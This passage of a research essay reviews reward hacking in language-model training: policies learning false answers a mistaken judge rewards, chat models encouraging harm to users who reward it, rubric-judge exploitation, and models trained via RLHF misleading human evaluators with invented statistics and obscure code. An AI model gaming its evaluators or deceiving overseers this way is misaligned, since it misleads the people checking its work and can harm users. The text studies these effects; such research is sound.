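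A policy can't satisfy judges like these just by answering wrongly about fruit, because Judge A rejects "red" as firmly as Judge B rejects "blue". But it could still memorize which falsehood goes with which name, much as Mallen and colleagues' models learned to make errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Only a test on a topic that never came up in training can show whether the policy memorized these pairs or learned a model of the judge.

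For that step, the researchers would make two copies of each trained policy and teach them about the judges' other views with synthetic documents. In the first copy's documents, Judge A believes that a violin has five strings and Judge B believes that it has six. The second copy's documents swap the two beliefs. Both copies then have to tell Judge A how many strings a violin has. (It has four.) The measure is

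J = P(five | A believes five, B believes six) − P(five | A believes six, B believes five).

If a policy has only memorized its training answers, or has learned to give wrong answers on certain topics, the two copies should answer alike, and J should be close to 0. If it gives whatever answer it predicts the judge will approve, J should be close to 1. A policy might also come to treat one of the falsehoods in the documents as true, but both copies get documents about both falsehoods, so this effect should largely cancel out. Asking the same question with an accurate judge named in the prompt would show whether the policy can still give the right answer.

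Two further measurements would make the model sizes comparable. The researchers should measure J before training as well and look at the increase, because chat models may already adapt their answers to a named listener. They should also ask each copy directly what Judge A believes. Suppose a small policy answers this correctly 50% of the time and has a J of 0.30, while a large one answers correctly 90% of the time and has a J of 0.54. If neither shows any effect in the cases where it answers incorrectly, both follow the judge in 60% of the cases where they answer correctly. The large policy's higher J would then come from better recall of the judge's belief rather than a stronger tendency to follow the judge.

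The researchers should also vary the number of topics each judge is mistaken about, from one to ten to a hundred, to see at what number each size of policy stops memorizing answers and starts predicting the judge. For the larger numbers, each judge's mistakes would need a common source, such as an outdated textbook, so that a policy could work out the judge's opinion on topics the policy had never been asked about.

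## Whether model size or the amount of optimization drives the effect

Further training made o3 follow its grader more closely, with no change in its size. The fruit experiment instead compared models of different sizes under the same reinforcement learning settings. If a larger policy exploits a mistaken judge more, its size could be the cause, or the same settings could have optimized it more. To separate these explanations, it helps to know how a given amount of optimization should change a policy of any size. An exact formula describes this change for training with a KL penalty.

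### Where training with a KL penalty should end

Take a question with one true and one false answer. Let p₀ be the probability that the policy gives the false answer before training, and p the probability afterwards. The judge gives the false answer a reward of r_F and the true one a reward of r_T, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Training then tries to maximize

p·r_F + (1 − p)·r_T − β·[p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

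The first two terms are the average reward, and the square bracket is the KL divergence from the starting model. At the best value of p, a tiny change in p makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

(r_F − r_T) − β·[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0.

Solving for the odds gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp((r_F − r_T)/β).

So the trained odds of a false answer equal the starting odds times exp(reward gap/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the general form for any number of answers, where each answer's trained probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). They interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives only the answers with the highest reward, whatever their starting probabilities.

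In the apple example the reward gap was 0.85. With a rounder gap of 0.8, the formula gives these rates of false answers after training:

| β | Policy that starts at 5% false | Policy that starts at 0.5% false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Larger models usually make fewer mistakes before this training, so the right-hand column could represent a larger policy. At a β of 0.2, that policy ends up with less than a third as many falsehoods as the policy in the other column. Better prior knowledge alone should therefore lead to fewer falsehoods at the same β, so if falsehoods increase with size, something else must be causing the increase.

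Holding the KL divergence equal instead of β doesn't change this. The policy that starts at 5% false answers needs a divergence of about 1.7 nats to reach 74%, and the one that starts at 0.5% needs about 3.4. The lie-detector experiments fit this pattern, since the larger models were more honest to begin with and mostly stayed more honest at a fixed divergence.

When the penalty is weak, the prior hardly matters. At a β of 0.05, the starting coefficient in the fruit experiment, even a false answer with a starting probability of one in a million would end up at about 90%. If β had stayed there and training had run to completion, policies of every size would have reached about the same probability of giving the false answer. Any difference between them would then reflect how close each was to that probability when training stopped.

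### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every question separately, as if the policy had access to the judge's verdict on each answer. A real policy uses the same weights for every question, and it has to infer from the passage which answer is true and whether the judge will get the question wrong.

The starting rate of false answers strongly affects the targeting score. Suppose a weak policy starts with 35% false answers on every subject and a strong one with 5%. Training uses a β of 0.2, and false answers earn 0.8 more reward than true ones on fruit and 0.8 less on other subjects. According to the formula, the weak policy ends up with 97% false answers on fruit and 1% elsewhere, a targeting score of 96 points. The strong policy ends up with 74% and 0.1%, a score of 74 points. The formula therefore predicts the opposite of the reported trend. It in effect assumes that the weak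 policy understands every passage perfectly, which it does not. If the fruit trend is real, it probably comes from something the formula ignores, such as reading accuracy or learning speed.

The formula also treats the reward gap as fixed, although a more capable policy might find falsehoods that the judge rates higher. Increasing the reward gap by β·ln 10, or about 0.46 at a β of 0.2, offsets starting odds that are ten times lower. The gap had little room to grow in the apple example, because the judge already gave "square" a 90% chance of being true. It may have plenty of room in open-ended tasks, where a longer or more persuasive answer can keep earning more reward.

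Finally, training may stop long before it reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the target that the reward defines from how closely training approximates it. A policy's speed of learning affects only how closely it approximates the target, which includes the judge's mistakes.

A larger policy doesn't necessarily learn faster either, because a policy that starts by producing the falsehood only 0.5% of the time has few examples to learn from. For a single question with no penalty, plain gradient ascent on the log-odds takes about eight times as many steps to get from 0.5% to 50% as from 5% to 50%. A larger policy has to learn considerably more from each example to make up for that delay.

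### Starting odds in practice

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, partly test the argument from starting odds. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users rewarded responses that were bad for them. One, an aspiring fashion model, wanted encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. The other half wanted sensible advice.

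The researchers measured how much more harmfully a policy responded to the first half than to the second. This is built much like the targeting score, although it measures harmful encouragement and political flattery, not false statements. Using the largest gap each model reached during training, they found that the effect of size depended on the setting:

| Setting | Rank correlation between size and exploitation |
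|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

In the therapy setting, the larger chat models' resistance seems to come from their safety training. When Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had no prior safety training, both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. We would expect this from the formula, since safety training lowers the starting odds of a harmful response.

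The models' behaviour before training poorly predicted their behaviour afterwards. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable gap. The 4-billion-parameter model showed none for the first half of its training, then overtook the two smallest models. The researchers drew only 100 samples from each model before training, too few to detect rare behaviour reliably. A response with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from 100 samples about 61% of the time. At a β of 0.1, that starting probability would be enough for training to make the response dominant.

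Their other measure of starting odds is harder to dismiss. Within each family, larger models assigned lower probabilities to harmful responses, but this pattern did not reverse between settings as the effect of size on exploitation did. Something other than the starting odds must have made the larger models exploit users more in two of the three settings.

The most likely explanation for an effect of size is that larger models are better at recognizing which users will reward harm. In the therapy setting, the prompt explicitly described vulnerable users. In the general advice setting, the only clue was how much a user's message seemed to ask for approval. Making the advice chatbot a therapist removed the positive correlation with size. Also adding explicit descriptions of the users and removing the differences in writing style brought the correlation close to the negative one in the therapy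 setting. Larger models may therefore respond more cautiously to an explicit warning but also make better use of a subtle cue. This advantage should matter less for a fruit policy, where the cue is the subject of the question, which even a small model can recognize.

### Policies of different sizes against the same judge

The older comparison by Gao and colleagues found almost no effect of policy size. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and had it label training data for smaller judges. Then they trained GPT-3 policies against the smaller judges and used the original reward model to measure the answers' real quality. Under reinforcement learning, real quality followed

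R = d(a − b·ln d), where d = √KL.

It rises and then falls, peaking at d = exp(a/b − 1), where a and b are constants that depend on the judge.

Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest real scores at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points. The gap between the judge's score and the real score, which measures how much a policy exploited the judge, was also nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training. It had also moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps, so there was no sign that it learned faster. The results were similar with a much larger judge.

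Gao and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian view might explain this. If training only updates a prior, a larger policy may differ mainly in having a more accurate prior. But they tested only two sizes and considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a judge. They warn that the pattern might not hold for models that can.

The researchers also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because real quality at any given divergence was the same with or without it. Weakening the penalty therefore had the same effect as training for longer, although they suspected that this depended on their settings.

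Smaller models did worse when trained directly on preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarize Reddit posts. At the same penalty coefficient, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point, which means it was optimized more, and it began to over-optimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimization.

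The smaller models also relied more on response length, which explained more of the variation in how much training had raised each response's probability. Length also explained more at every model size when the KL budget was tight. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest features of its data. If so, a small fruit policy might be more likely to learn "answer falsely" than "answer falsely about fruit", which would lower its targeting score without making it more truthful.

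More recently, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models checked the judge's work. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

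In all three policies, the share of undeserved new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points over training. All three ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the stronger models scored the larger policies higher. The larger policies therefore deserved more of their GPT-4o-mini scores.

Changing the judge made far more difference than changing the policy's size. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of undeserved credit for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15 and 21%, with no upward trend. With GPT-4o-mini, the same policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it kept most of its improvement. These results agree with Wang's mathematics experiments, where the judge's quality also mattered more than the policy's size. Mahmoud and colleagues also show that,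 with a weak judge, exploitation can grow with training in much the same way at every size.

### An earlier decline in larger policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide the best evidence that larger policies exploit a judge sooner, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge chose between them, and training made the chosen story more probable. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes, provided the reference ratings.

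The researchers used two kinds of judge. One reasoned in writing before giving its verdict, and the other gave only the verdict. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the reference ratings peaked at very different times:

| Policy size | Peak in the reference rating |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Near the end of about 460 steps |
| 4B | Around step 320 |
| 8B | Around step 130 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, but it began to decline long before the others. With an answer-only judge of the same size, larger policies got higher ratings and did not decline early. The 8-billion-parameter policy was still near its best at step 450.

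This fits the idea that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues caution that the curves don't show the cause. They compared the policies at equal numbers of steps, not at equal KL divergence. The largest policy may have moved further from its starting point with each step, and so reached the same point of over-optimization earlier without being any better at exploiting the judge. Gao and colleagues found that their larger policy moved less per step, so there is no general rule for how model size affects the distance moved.

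It is also unclear why the kind of judge mattered. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often on stories written by people, so they looked like the better judges before training. But the two kinds of judge differed in how they had been trained as well as in whether they reasoned. The reference model was also an answer-only model from the same family, so it may have shared some preferences with the answer-only judges. When a different model compared stories from the two groups of 4-billion-parameter policies, it preferred the stories from policies trained with answer-only judges in just 42 of 80 cases.

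A high rating didn't rule out that the policy was exploiting the judge. In one run with an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. Because the task was creative writing, nobody measured whether the policies said anything false.

Stronger optimization was not harmful in itself. In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, the researchers varied the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, and the weakest penalty produced the highest reference rating. A KL penalty also limits real improvement, so weakening it does harm only once further gains have to come from the judge's mistakes.

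Researchers could separate the effect of size from that of optimization by rerunning the fruit experiment with several model sizes from one family and recording the rate of false answers, the judge's score and the KL divergence throughout each run. If the curves for different sizes matched when plotted against divergence but not against steps, size would affect only how quickly the policy diverges. If a larger policy answered more fruit questions falsely at every level of divergence, size would have an effect of its own.

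### How much optimization a judge can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy can safely move given how much data its judge has learned from. They show mathematically, for a simplified model of training, that the best achievable gain in real quality grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL budget. If K is much smaller than ln M, the policy could safely move further. If it is much larger, the policy is using up a budget that the judge's knowledge can't support, and it risks over-optimization.

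Extra data helps little. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data increases the achievable gain by only about 40%. The predicted curve fitted well in experiments over this range, although a plain logarithm sometimes did about as well. These experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of real quality. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

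The experiments reweighted or selected among answers from a single 4-billion-parameter policy, so they can't show how policy size affects the result. The law assumes that the judge's labels reflect real quality apart from random noise, but the fruit judge's error was not random. More labels of the same kind would only have made the judge more consistently wrong about fruit, and a KL budget that grew with the number of labels would have given the policy more room to exploit that mistake.

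### What the policy and the judge can see

If more optimization against an imperfect judge leads to more deception, the effect should appear with human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to check the results within a time limit. For each question about a story, the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it.

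After training, people approved the models' work more often, but it was hardly more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task and judge used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judge trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, judge trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

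These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained models were not simply getting different questions wrong. Some of their arguments cited invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

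Other researchers later examined the code for the story task and found that the policy was missing most of the story and the judge had none of it. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the average length was about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, more than 86% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument.

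The researchers first reproduced the original pattern for the judge trained on general preferences, in which the judge's score rose during training while the policy's accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, had the policy reason before answering, and revised the judge's instructions. With these changes, the policy's accuracy rose from about 49%, no better than guessing, to more than 70%.

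When the researchers again removed the text that had been missing but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing but no longer fell as the judge's score rose. So the full stories accounted for most of the improvement, but the new model or the new instructions had already removed the decline. The researchers didn't repeat the programming experiment, the tests with people, or the runs with the task-specific judge. Missing text may have mattered less in the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

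The original team replied that they had limited the judge's view deliberately, to imitate human evaluators, who often don't have time to check a long article. They had not prompted the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. They added that shortening inputs is common in widely used training software, and that companies with less computing power may well do it. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

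The KL formula helps to explain what happened. If the judge can't see the story, a true answer and an equally well-argued false one earn the same reward on average. The reward gap is then zero, so training leaves the odds of a true answer unchanged. It still rewards persuasive arguments, and these make the wrong answers more convincing. There are four possible cases:

| | Judge sees the story | Judge doesn't see the story |
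|---|---|---|
| **Policy sees the story** | The truth earns more, and the policy can find it | The policy can find the truth, but it earns nothing extra |
| **Policy doesn't see enough of it** | The truth earns more, but the policy has to guess | The policy has to guess, and only persuasion earns more |

The original experiment belongs in the bottom right and the corrected one in the top left. Nobody ran the other two, so it isn't clear whether it mattered more to give the full story to the policy or to the judge. A hurried human evaluator falls somewhere between the two columns, so restricting the judge's view is a reasonable simplification. Restricting the policy in the same way is harder to justify, because developers would normally want the model to read the text it answers questions about.

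More optimization can therefore make a policy more accurate, more persuasive or more deceptive, depending on what the policy and the judge can see. The fruit experiment belongs in the top left because both models had the whole passage, but the judge misread it whenever the subject was fruit. Longer training should then make a policy more truthful about most subjects but less truthful about fruit, even if the judge is given more text to read.
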